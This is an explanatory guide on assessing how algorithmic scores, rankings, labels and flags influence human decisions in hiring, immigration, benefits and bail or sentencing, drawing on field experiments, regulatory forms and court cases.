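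The main evidence is the event log. In a survey for *Accountability Capture* (2025), 87% of participating organisations automatically recorded information about their systems, commonly including usage logs. Only 15% agreed that they were failing to record something they should. This gives an assessor little reassurance, because a log good enough for billing or maintenance may not show whether a file was open when someone rejected the applicant. Many records are also kept manually, so a request for records should cover spreadsheets and emails.

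### Step 3: record each screen as the decision-maker saw it

Screen captures should come from an ordinary user's account, since a supplier's demonstration may use different settings. They should show what was visible before the user scrolled or clicked. If the software has changed since the decision, training slides from the period often contain the old screens.

Manuals for managers matter too, because someone may have narrowed the list before the decision-maker saw it. The UK Home Office uses a tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next immigration action to consider. The Home Office's *IPIC Reference Manual* (2023) has instructions for managers on filtering recommendations by action and case type and then allocating them to work groups. A capture of the caseworker's screen alone would not show these choices. The Home Office told the ICO that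 the programme saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider", so the tool also takes over part of choosing cases.

### Step 4: list every output, its timing and whether the person could decide without it

The list should include outputs that people don't usually think of as advice, such as a colour, a position on the page or a box that is already ticked. For each output, the assessor uses the log to compare when the system produced it, when the decision-maker first saw it, when they opened the underlying evidence, and when they saved the decision. If a recruiter saved a rejection at 10:02 and first opened the candidate's file at 10:14, the file can't have informed the rejection.

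Whether someone could decide without the system's output depends on the scale of the task. In the hiring case, a recruiter could judge any one applicant by reading the file. But without the score, the recruiters would need some other way to choose which 150 of the 1,000 files to open. Performance targets and staffing figures help show whether they would have time for that.

### Step 5: read the settings

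The assessor should ask for the configuration file and its change history, and check them for cut-offs, sort orders, pre-selections and filters. The vendor contract can help establish who chose each setting. An employer that accepted the vendor's default may never have decided where "weak" begins.

Some settings don't appear on any screen. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, a campaign group's analysis of the IPIC documents, reports that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. According to Computer Weekly, the group's August 2025 complaint alleges "design nudges" towards accepting recommendations with little scrutiny. Checking the configuration can confirm the difference in time limits, but not that this difference made anyone accept a recommendation.

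Outsiders may be unable to get this evidence. The ICO (2024) ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the IPIC business rules under a freedom-of-information exemption for immigration controls. The entry in the register should then be "unknown", because a missing document is not evidence that a feature had no effect.

### Step 6: ask where the output goes next

A score can affect decisions beyond the one it was made for. In the hiring case, the interview panel may receive the score and summary, and would then start from the same information that got the person an interview. The employer may also keep the score and use it when the person applies again. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of connected systems, data exports and everyone with access.

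Output may also pass between products from different companies. An employer that bought one product may find that one company calculates the score and another company's language model writes the summary. Under the Colorado draft, a company that builds another firm's covered tool into its own must obtain that firm's documentation and pass it on.

### The register for the hiring case

| Feature | What it does | When it acts | Can the recruiter decide without it? | Evidence to ask for |
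|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 0 to 100 | Gives each applicant a number that also sets their label and place in the list | Before a recruiter sees the applicant | Yes for one applicant; for all 1,000, only with another way to choose files | Score log, vendor documents |
| Sort order | Puts the highest scores first | When the list loads | Yes, if recruiters can change the order and have time to look further down | Screen captures, sort setting, list positions of the 150 opened files |
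| Label | Divides applicants into strong, possible and weak | Before a recruiter sees the applicant | Yes, by reading the file | Cut-offs and their change history, training slides |
| Pre-selected "reject" | Marks weak applicants for rejection unless a recruiter changes the choice | When a recruiter reaches the applicant | Yes, but only by changing the choice | Screen recording, times of confirmations and changes |
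| Three-line summary | Gives recruiters a short account they can read instead of the file | Before a recruiter opens the file | Yes, by opening the file, as recruiters did for 150 applicants | Saved summaries alongside the original applications |

Several facts are still missing: how many applicants the tool labelled weak, whether the 150 opened files were the top 150, whether recruiters confirmed rejections one at a time or in batches, and whether interviewers saw the score. The register shows where the tool could influence decisions, but its actual influence has to be measured separately.

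### How minor features can settle a case together

Suppose an applicant spent three years caring for a relative and explains this in her cover letter. The tool deducts a few points for the employment gap, which puts her one point below the cut-off for "possible". The tool therefore ranks her lower, labels her "weak" and pre-selects rejection. Its summary mentions the gap but not the reason. A recruiter confirms the rejection without opening her file.

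No single feature caused the applicant's rejection, and removing one might not have prevented it. Without the pre-selection, the recruiter would still have seen a weak label and a discouraging summary. A better summary would have made little difference if nobody read that far down the list. An assessor who switches off one feature at a time could therefore conclude that each is harmless, even though the applicant would have had an interview with all of them off. The features need testing together as well as separately. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by applying its exemption to a whole system.

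Small effects also multiply across stages. In the hiring case, an average applicant has a 15% chance that a recruiter opens their file, then a 40% chance of an interview, then a one-in-three chance of a job, which makes 2% overall. If the tool's features cut someone's chance by a fifth at each stage, the three chances become 12%, 32% and about 27%, and the overall chance falls to about 1%, or about half the average applicant's.

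### What official forms record and what they miss

A trace can start from a government's published record. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) started from a municipal register's entry for Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers assess eligibility for welfare. The entry was not enough to understand the tool's place in the process, so the researchers used methods from safety science to reconstruct the operations and oversight around it.

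Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The directive that requires this covers scores, summaries and résumé screening, even when an officer makes the decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists questions that any assessor could use. Departments must describe the system's role and output, identify any assessment that no human currently performs, and give their performance targets and the change they expect. Other questions cover whether the audit trail records every recommendation and the system version that produced it, and whether the department logs overrides.

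But the form has no question about sort order, pre-selected answers or the number of files that officers never open. A department using the tool from the hiring case could answer every question accurately without disclosing the 850 unopened files. It could mention them in its answer to the open-ended question about the system's role, but it would not have to.

The scoring also makes a system look safer when a department doesn't know the answer to a question about risk. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that doesn't know an answer should select the option with the lowest score. Departments complete the form themselves, during design and again before launch, so even an honest first published version describes how they expect the system to be used. Scheduled updates can correct this if someone has checked how officers actually use it.

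Departments don't complete the form for some tools that could affect outcomes. The immigration department's inventory marks several triage tools "Not required", including one that assigns study permit applications to officers, on the ground that such tools don't recommend or make a decision about a client. The classification may be correct, because the scope guide excludes triage by simple legal criteria and unmodified systems from before April 2020. But if some officers approve more applications than others, the choice of officer can change the outcome. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers a tool that assigns caseworkers by case complexity if the assignment could affect the decision.

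UK government departments and many frontline public bodies must publish ATRS records, and OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* counted 125 records by April 2026. Each record has fields for how the tool fits into the process, what information it provides, and what people decide and review. The UK government's guidance for completing the records, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), suggests about 150 words for the whole section on decision-making, which is too short to describe each screen and setting.

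The guidance includes a fictional council that uses a tool to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. In the human review field, the council writes that staff "sense check" the allocations and can override them, but not how many they examine individually. The benefits field is more informative because it gives the expected saving, which is four weeks' work for five full-time employees. At 37 hours a week, that is 740 hours, or about 15 minutes of staff time per child. An assessor should ask which checks staff used to do in those 15 minutes, and whether anyone still does them.

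## Ranking and shortlists

A ranked list can lead to rejections even when the software doesn't recommend rejecting anyone. Recruiters start at the top, pay less attention as they go down, and stop when they run out of time or have enough candidates. Applicants below that point are rejected without anyone reading their files. A shortlist therefore differs from a queue in which everyone is eventually served and position mainly affects the wait.

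### How position becomes an outcome

A simple examination model splits an applicant's chances into two parts:

probability of being chosen = probability of being looked at × probability of being chosen once seen

Suppose recruiters who read the files of two equally good applicants would interview each 40% of the time. One applicant is ranked 10th, where recruiters open 95% of files, and so has a 38% chance of an interview. The other is ranked 200th, where they open 5%, and has a 2% chance. A much stronger applicant, whom recruiters would interview 80% of the time after reading the file, has less than a 1% chance if ranked 400th, where they open only 1% of files.

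In this model, position matters only through the first factor, but position bias can also affect the second if a recruiter thinks better of a file because it came near the top. Choosing the top applicants because they are better is not position bias, even though it looks the same in a hiring log.

In the hiring case, recruiters opened 150 of 1,000 files. If they worked straight down the list, the sort order acted as a cut-off at 150th place. Suppose the 150th applicant scored 71 and the next scored 70. The pass mark of 71 resulted from the number of applicants and the hours recruiters had, not from a decision by anyone at the employer, and a busier month would have raised it. The labels wouldn't reveal this cut-off, since the tool could label 250 applicants "strong" and recruiters would still never read 100 of their files.

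When recruiters have time to open only 150 of 1,000 files, a ranking changes which ones they open. In an arbitrary order, every applicant would have a 15% chance of having their file opened. Sorting by score raises that chance to nearly 100% for the person in 10th place and cuts it to almost nothing for the person in 700th. The number of unopened files doesn't measure this influence, because 850 would stay unopened in any order.

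### Experiments that separate position from quality

People may choose items at the top of a list because of their position, or because good software puts better items first. Researchers can separate these two explanations by changing the order while keeping the items the same.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. In the first phase, with 29 usable recordings, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Attention dropped after the fifth or sixth result, where students usually had to scroll, and again after the tenth, where the page ended. Students also chose before looking at many of the other results. When they clicked the top result, they had already looked at the second in 57% of cases and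 at the sixth in only 4%.

In the second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of the results for some students. Of 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page reversed. On 36 pages in the swapped group, independent judges rated the second result as more relevant than the first. Students clicked only the first on 10 of those pages and only the second on seven. Where the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only the first on 15 pages and only the second on one. Relevance therefore affected which result students clicked, but position partly offset its effect.

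Students who saw the search results in reverse order looked further down the page, and the average rank of the results they clicked rose from 2.66 to 4.03, but they still ended up with less relevant results. Each group had only five or six students, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The title of a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, suggests that trust in the ranking has since weakened.

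*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analyzes 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers its usual ranking and others a random order. About 31% of the searches were in random order. In those searches, customers clicked hotels in the top five positions about 6 percentage points more often than hotels below 20th place. But once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it.

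Under Expedia's usual ranking, lower-ranked hotels got fewer clicks and fewer bookings per click. Without the group that saw hotels in random order, an analyst could have attributed both to position. Ursu estimated that one position was worth $2.64 on average, and the published version, *The Power of Rankings*, revised this to $1.92. Earlier research without a random order had produced estimates as high as $35. An assessor who has only ordinary hiring logs faces the same risk of overestimating the effect of ranking.

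Ursu also examined searches in which Expedia placed an advertisement in fifth position, pushing the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth. The hotel's click rate fell by about 2 percentage points, although its rank among the hotels hadn't changed. This suggests that customers clicked less because going further down the page took effort, not because they thought the hotel was worse. The data contain more bookings than a normal sample would, and they include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out customers who looked at a randomly ordered list and gave up without clicking.

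In four US experiments, Epstein and Robertson (2015, reprinted in Epstein's 2023 testimony to the US Senate) gave participants the same 30 search results about an Australian election and varied only their order. The number who said they would vote for the candidate favoured by the order rose by between 37% and 63% in relative terms. In the largest of these experiments, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50% to 69% of participants in the two groups with biased orders.

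The fifth experiment involved 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, and the increase was only 10.6%. These voters knew the candidates well, which may explain the smaller effect and makes them more similar to experienced reviewers.

Epstein has been involved in much of the later work. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a 39.0% increase using a British election. A warning about the biased order cut this to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the increase. In an experiment with 202 people, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reported an increase of 14.3% after one biased search and 22.6% after three.

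An independent test raised doubts about how the effect works. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed 364 people with mild views on a topic ten search results, half on each side. They varied how strongly the order favoured one side, but this made no significant difference to how much attitudes changed. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on a single page of results, so they probably considered more of the list than people usually do.

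The pages participants opened did matter. When all the supporting pages came first, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive, compared with 32% when all the opposing pages came first. Attitudes in these two groups moved in opposite directions, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Ursu's results also fit the explanation that order works mainly by determining what people open. An assessor should therefore look at which files recruiters opened before asking whether the ranking biased their judgement of those files.

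### How far the results apply to recruiters

None of these participants was reviewing job applicants, and recent recruitment research provides little evidence about people who do. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that fairness tests should measure a candidate's exposure, which falls with rank, instead of who gets selected. But it assumes, without measuring it, that recruiters give more attention to top candidates. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for short-term work, the chance that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first and 16th positions. The order wasn't random, so better recommendations at the top could explain some or all of the fall.

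The part of the effect that comes from limited time probably carries over to professionals. An expert can't judge a file they never open, and training doesn't give them more time to read. The UK regulator's findings about low scorers' unopened answers are consistent with this. A recruiter who needs 60 interviewees will read further down the list than a traveller who needs one hotel, but 1,000 applications are also far more than a page of search results.

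Ursu's finding that position stops mattering after a click is less likely to carry over to decisions about people. Customers got new information from a hotel's page, and they could not infer its quality from its place in a random list. A recruiter may open a file knowing that the software ranked it first, and may see the score again inside. The US admissions experiment, in which officers read whole files and a higher score had no detectable effect, is better evidence on this point. Together, the studies suggest that a ranking has most influence where professionals read only part of the list.

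If an employer's tool gives a language model a batch of CVs to compare, an applicant's rank may also depend partly on where their CV appears in the batch. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that language models have their own position bias when they process lists. An assessor can check for this by running the same CVs through the tool in several orders and comparing the rankings.

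### What the draft EU guidelines say about recruitment tools

Section 3.4.2 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers recruitment and selection. A tool that evaluates candidates is covered if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by producing a shortlist or prioritising certain applicants, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. The Commission also treats analysis as filtering if it affects who reaches the later stages.

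One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, a "top 5" and labels such as "high fit". Recruiters can review and override the results, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input to their decisions. Another is a background-check tool that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. Employers may move applicants labelled high risk down the list or exclude them before anyone reads their files.

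The Commission would exempt tools that only do the following:

- confirm a professional qualification against an official register;
- schedule interviews;
- extract information from CVs and organise it in a database that recruiters can search.

The database example leaves open how search results are ordered. If the software orders them by estimated fit, it evaluates candidates, and the exemption should no longer apply. An alphabetical list involves no evaluation, but position bias could still favour people whose names come early in the alphabet. The Commission's test would miss this influence, although an assessor could find it in the logs.

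Tools that candidates use for themselves, such as one that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, fall outside this category.

### Mobley v. Workday

The US lawsuit Mobley v. Workday concerns the responsibility of the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's platform and got none. He alleges that the platform's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

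In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated screening and rejection to its software. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley cited a rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. An assessor can look for similar timestamps, although an employer's own fixed rule, such as a required licence, could also produce an overnight rejection.

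In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The alleged common practice was the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. The judge gave this approval despite Workday's argument that its customers used the tools in different ways.

These two orders established that a supplier can face such claims even though employers formally make the decisions, but not that Workday's rankings changed anyone's outcome or that its tools discriminate. An assessor should check the court docket for later orders before relying on the case.

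### Signs that a ranking is acting as a cut-off

Most of the evidence is in the applicant database and its logs. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a check that helps determine whether the system materially influenced the decision.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The list sorts by score by default | Recruiters change the order, or read every file | Log of sort changes; share of files opened for each vacancy |
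| Each page shows only a few applicants | Recruiters click through to the last page | Log of pages viewed |
| Recruiters open fewer files further down | They skip people whose job titles, visible in the list, look unsuitable | Compare similar applicants who had different ranks in different vacancies |
| Recruiters select fewer people further down | The score identifies people they would have chosen anyway | Ask recruiters to judge a mix of opened and unopened files with scores and ranks hidden |
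| Openings or selections drop suddenly at a page break | A label boundary or minimum requirement falls at the same place | See whether the drop moves when the page length changes |

The overall selection rate can mislead unless the assessor splits it into the two factors of the examination model. Suppose the log in the hiring case shows that recruiters didn't simply read the top 150 files:

| Rank | Applicants | Files opened | Interviews | Interviews per file opened | Interviews per applicant |
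|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 42% | 42% |
| 101–300 | 200 | 50 | 18 | 36% | 9% |
| 301–1,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 | Unknown | 0% |

Applicants in the top 100 were more than four times as likely to get an interview as those in the next 200. But recruiters liked the files they opened almost equally well in both groups. Most of the gap comes from the 150 files in the second group that nobody opened. If those files were as good as the 50 that recruiters opened, about 54 more applicants would have met their standard for an interview. With only 60 interview places, some of them would have displaced people from the top 100.

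That estimate depends on how recruiters chose the 50 files. If they picked the most promising job titles, the rest would probably have done worse, and fewer people would have missed an interview because of the ranking than estimated. A blind reading of a random sample from the unopened files can test this. The sample should also include people ranked below 300, because the log contains no information about how recruiters would have judged them. Randomly reordering the list for new vacancies is a stronger test, but an employer has to agree to it in advance.

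A sharp drop at a page break in how often recruiters open files is useful evidence that the ranking influences them, because applicants ranked next to each other rarely differ sharply in quality. Suppose the list shows 25 applicants per page, and across many vacancies recruiters open the 25th file 80% of the time and the 26th 45% of the time. If the two applicants' scores typically differ by less than a point, the page break is a much more likely cause than merit. The absence of a sharp drop is weaker evidence that the ranking has no influence, because recruiters using a continuously scrolling list may open files less and less often and still stop long before the end.

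## Scores, risk labels and eligibility flags

Recruiters have usually seen a number or a word about an applicant before they open the file. A ranking mainly affects which files people read, but scores, labels and flags can also affect what people conclude from them. A score pulls the reader's own estimate towards it, a label can put people who differ only slightly into different categories, and a flag leaves the reader having to justify a decision that goes against it.

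### How each one acts on the decision-maker

A simple formula describes anchoring:

final estimate = first estimate + w × (number shown − first estimate)

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores the number and 1 for someone who adopts it. The loan officer who cut a planned £10,000 limit to £5,000 after seeing a figure of £2,000 moved five-eighths of the way towards it, so w was about 0.63.

A much smaller weight can decide a close case. Suppose a caseworker investigates a claim when she thinks the chance of an overpayment is above 35%. Her own estimate for one claim is 30%, but the screen shows 70%. With w at 0.2, she ends at 38% and investigates. If she had started at 10%, she would have ended at 22% and paid the claim, even though the score would have moved her estimate further.

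Risk scores can also change how people balance risk against other considerations, as Green and Chen (2021) found in laboratory work cited by Lee and colleagues. A judge who sees a risk score may therefore think less about matters the score leaves out, such as a defendant's job or children.

Labels add a different problem. Suppose a benefits office scores claims from 0 to 100 and labels every claim at 60 or above "high risk":

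| Score | Claims with an overpayment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 29 in 100 | Medium risk |
| 61 | 30 in 100 | High risk |
| 95 | 47 in 100 | High risk |

The claims scored 61 and 95 are both labelled high risk despite a large difference in risk, while the claim scored 59 is labelled medium risk even though its risk is nearly the same as at 61. If caseworkers investigate 20% of medium-risk claims and 50% of high-risk ones, a claimant at 61 is two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one at 59. The label "high risk" also does not show that 70 of every 100 claims at 61 have no overpayment.

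Chance can determine which side of a cut-off someone falls on. Lee and colleagues' two admissions models were similarly accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Across all applicants, the average gap was about 1.5 points out of 10. The university used no cut-offs, but if it had labelled everyone at 8 or above "strong", the choice of model would have decided whether many applicants got the label.

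Cut-offs also reflect policy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a risk score that Virginia's Sentencing Commission built for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, so the commission set the cut-off to pick out the 25% with the lowest scores. In July 2004 the commission raised the cut-off by three points, and some defendants received the low-risk recommendation with scores that would have been too high in June.

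A flag can change the outcome of a benefit claim without changing the official's view of whether the claim is valid. Suppose that of 100 claims, 50 are plainly in order, 20 are plainly wrong and 30 are unclear. An official who pays unless there is a reason to withhold the money will pay 80 of them. If every claim is flagged and the official needs a reason to clear each flag before paying, the official will pay only 50. The 30 unclear claims now go unpaid, even if the official's view of each one is the same. Teaching staff to be sceptical of the software would not fix this, because an official may already doubt a flag but lack the document needed to clear it.

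### The bail trials in Dane County and Utah

The best field evidence comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges deciding bail shortly after an arrest. It combines all three forms of output. Two scores from 1 to 6 rate the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, and a flag marks an elevated risk of violence. A local formula turns these into a recommendation. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender.

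In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the court a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed interim data on the first cases of 1,891 people in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The court released 705 people without cash bail in each half of the sample, and the researchers concluded that the PSA had little overall impact on decisions.

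The equal totals hid changes in both directions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, split a slightly updated version of the data by what the tool recommended:

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the court did not see it | Cash bail when the court saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |

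Decisions moved towards the recommendation in both rows, and the movements cancelled out. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, so a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10 points), but decisions did not become more accurate.

The court's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the court had not seen it and in about 75% of cases where the court had the printout, so most of the agreement did not come from seeing the printout.

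RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* argues that these tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention because judges frequently disregard the recommendations. That may be true of the totals, but the tools could still change which defendants have to pay bail, even if the total number stays the same.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final Dane County results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found modest changes towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the court released 45% without cash bail when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from bail of $500 or less. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also had the printout, so the tool may have influenced the court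 partly through their arguments.

Griffin and colleagues found no change in new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness, and wrote that the PSA "simply had no effect", meaning on those measures. It still changed the outcome for anyone who had to find several hundred dollars because the printout showed a 5. Their best guess is that the scores distinguished risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimated that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of those arrested.

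A second trial, in four Utah counties, tested the PSA where judges had far less other evidence. They decided without hearing from lawyers or defendants, using the charges, a police statement of a paragraph or two and any criminal records they chose to look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from the trial. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases without the PSA and 28% with it. Each group had more than 3,000 such cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the tool recommended against release, the rate hardly changed.

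Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about six points in Utah, much the same as in Dane County, so these results don't suggest that judges rely more on a score when they have little else to go on. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, so they began with many more disagreements, and seeing the PSA removed roughly a tenth of them, compared with a little under a fifth in Dane County. The important difference was that Utah's changes nearly all favoured release, so they showed up in the overall release rate, which rose from 18% to 24%.

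Both trials showed or withheld the whole printout, so their results cannot separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the violence flag or the recommendation.

### Virginia's ticked box

Virginia's sentencing tool comes closer to separating a label from the score behind it. The cover sheet for a nonviolent offender shows the sentence range that the state's guidelines recommend. Staff tick a box just below it, marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", if the score is under the cut-off. Judges have to turn to later pages to see the score.

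Stevenson and Doleac used Virginia's felony sentencing records to compare defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants who barely qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The state used a separate score for sex offenders, with boxes that raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants who barely fell into a harsher box were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were 34% longer.

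These are large differences between people with almost the same score. But the nonviolent tick also affected whether a judge had to explain a lenient sentence. Judges must give written reasons for departing from the guidelines. With the box ticked, an alternative to the recommended jail or prison term counted as following the guidelines; without the tick, it counted as a departure. The box was therefore both a risk label and an eligibility flag, and the comparison cannot show how much of the jump came from each.

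Judges also used the box selectively, giving an alternative to fewer than half of the defendants recommended for one. The tool did not change the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders. As in Dane County, it changed who received which decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, likewise conclude that judges responded to the tool but that their discretion played a large part in its effect. The figures here come from the 2019 working paper.

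The sex-offender score could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from blame. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation is a hypothesis, but because of it an assessor should look at cases without a warning as well as those with one.

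### Child welfare, admissions and hiring

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the displayed scores to be wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether screeners followed the displayed score. According to Lee and colleagues, screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misjudged the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

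This is good evidence that the screeners used other information. The wrong scores may still have influenced them, since people can reject wrong scores more often than correct ones and still follow some of the wrong ones. An assessor also cannot assume that reviewers elsewhere will catch errors. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Allegheny's screeners could compare the score with the call and the family's records, which gave them a much better chance of noticing a mistake than a reviewer who has only the score and a short summary.

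In the admissions experiment, where the average effect was close to zero, a larger gap between the two possible scores did not produce a larger or steadier effect. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, showing the higher score went with an admission rate 3.7 percentage points lower. When the second model's score was four points higher, showing the higher score went with a rate 3.7 percentage points higher. This pattern looks more like chance than an influence of the scores on admissions decisions.

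Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but discounted modest differences. The second explanation is plausible because nearly half of the applicants with two different scores had scores only one point apart. If it is correct, officers might still have reacted to a 2 in place of a 9, a contrast the experiment hardly tested.

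In a University of Washington hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), participants screened résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups, and they tended to favour the same groups. A recommendation between candidates requires more of a response than a score out of 10, because the reader must either accept it or choose someone else. Participants also had no real vacancy to fill and no employer or colleagues to answer to. Lee and colleagues cite the experiment when they caution that their own null result may not hold where reviewers lack expertise or discretion.

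### Why some outputs moved decisions and others hardly did

No study varied all the relevant conditions, so any explanation has to come from comparing places that differ in many ways.

| Setting | What the tool showed | Other evidence | Change in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail | Two scores, a violence flag and a recommendation | A hearing with lawyers and a police statement | Agreement up 5.6 points in the interim data |
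| Utah bail | The same kinds of output | Paper file, no hearing | Release up from 20% to 28% where the tool recommended it |
| Virginia sentencing, nonviolent offences | A ticked or empty box, with the score further in | The criminal case, often after plea talks | Jail or prison down 6 points at the cut-off |
| Selective admissions | A score from 1 to 10 | The whole application | None detected between two possible scores |

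The influence of a score or label seems to depend partly on whether it recommends a decision and whether people must explain departing from it. The admissions score came with no recommended decision, and officers did not have to explain why they disagreed with it. Virginia's box named a course of action and changed which sentences needed written reasons. Virginia has also monitored how often judges follow its guidelines, and from 2009 this was part of the review when a judge sought reappointment. Such incentives can make a label influential even among people who learn nothing from it.

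An output doesn't change the decision when the decision-maker already agrees with it, as in most cases in Dane County. It may also fail to persuade a decision-maker who firmly disagrees. Utah's judges still imposed cash bail in most of the cases where the tool recommended release. Cases where the decision-maker is undecided are the most open to influence, so an assessor should examine those first, even if they are a small share of the total.

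Other evidence helps only if it can contradict the output. An admissions officer can read an essay that makes a low score look wrong. A hearing in Dane County provided information about someone's job and family, but that information could not easily show that a new-crime score of 5 was too high. Agreement rose by a similar amount in Dane County and Utah, which suggests that more material is not enough protection.

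Training is harder to judge as an indicator. *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), by the US campaign group Prison Policy Initiative, reports a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Yet the ticked box had a marked effect on sentences. A judge can act on a recommendation printed below the sentence range without understanding how the score works. Poor understanding of a tool therefore doesn't show that it has little influence, and may make it harder for a judge to recognise a case that the tool handles badly.

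Influence can also fade. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a Texas county that introduced a bail risk tool overnight. Releases on bonds that require no payment rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither change lasted beyond two months. A supplier's trial from the first weeks of use could therefore overstate the tool's present effect, and a recent sample could miss people the tool affected early on. An assessor should compare the date of every estimate with the date of the contested decision.

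### Influence that differs by group

An output can harm one group and help another, yet have no effect on average. The assessor should record such a difference as a separate finding, because an overall figure can hide it and a test of the software alone may not reveal it.

In Virginia, young defendants had higher risk scores because age was an input, but judges had long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length by 12%. The increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation, so their discretion reduced the tool's effect on young people but did not remove it.

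Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the risk assessment tool widened racial gaps in sentencing across Virginia, although their estimates could not exclude a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. The gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often showed leniency to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

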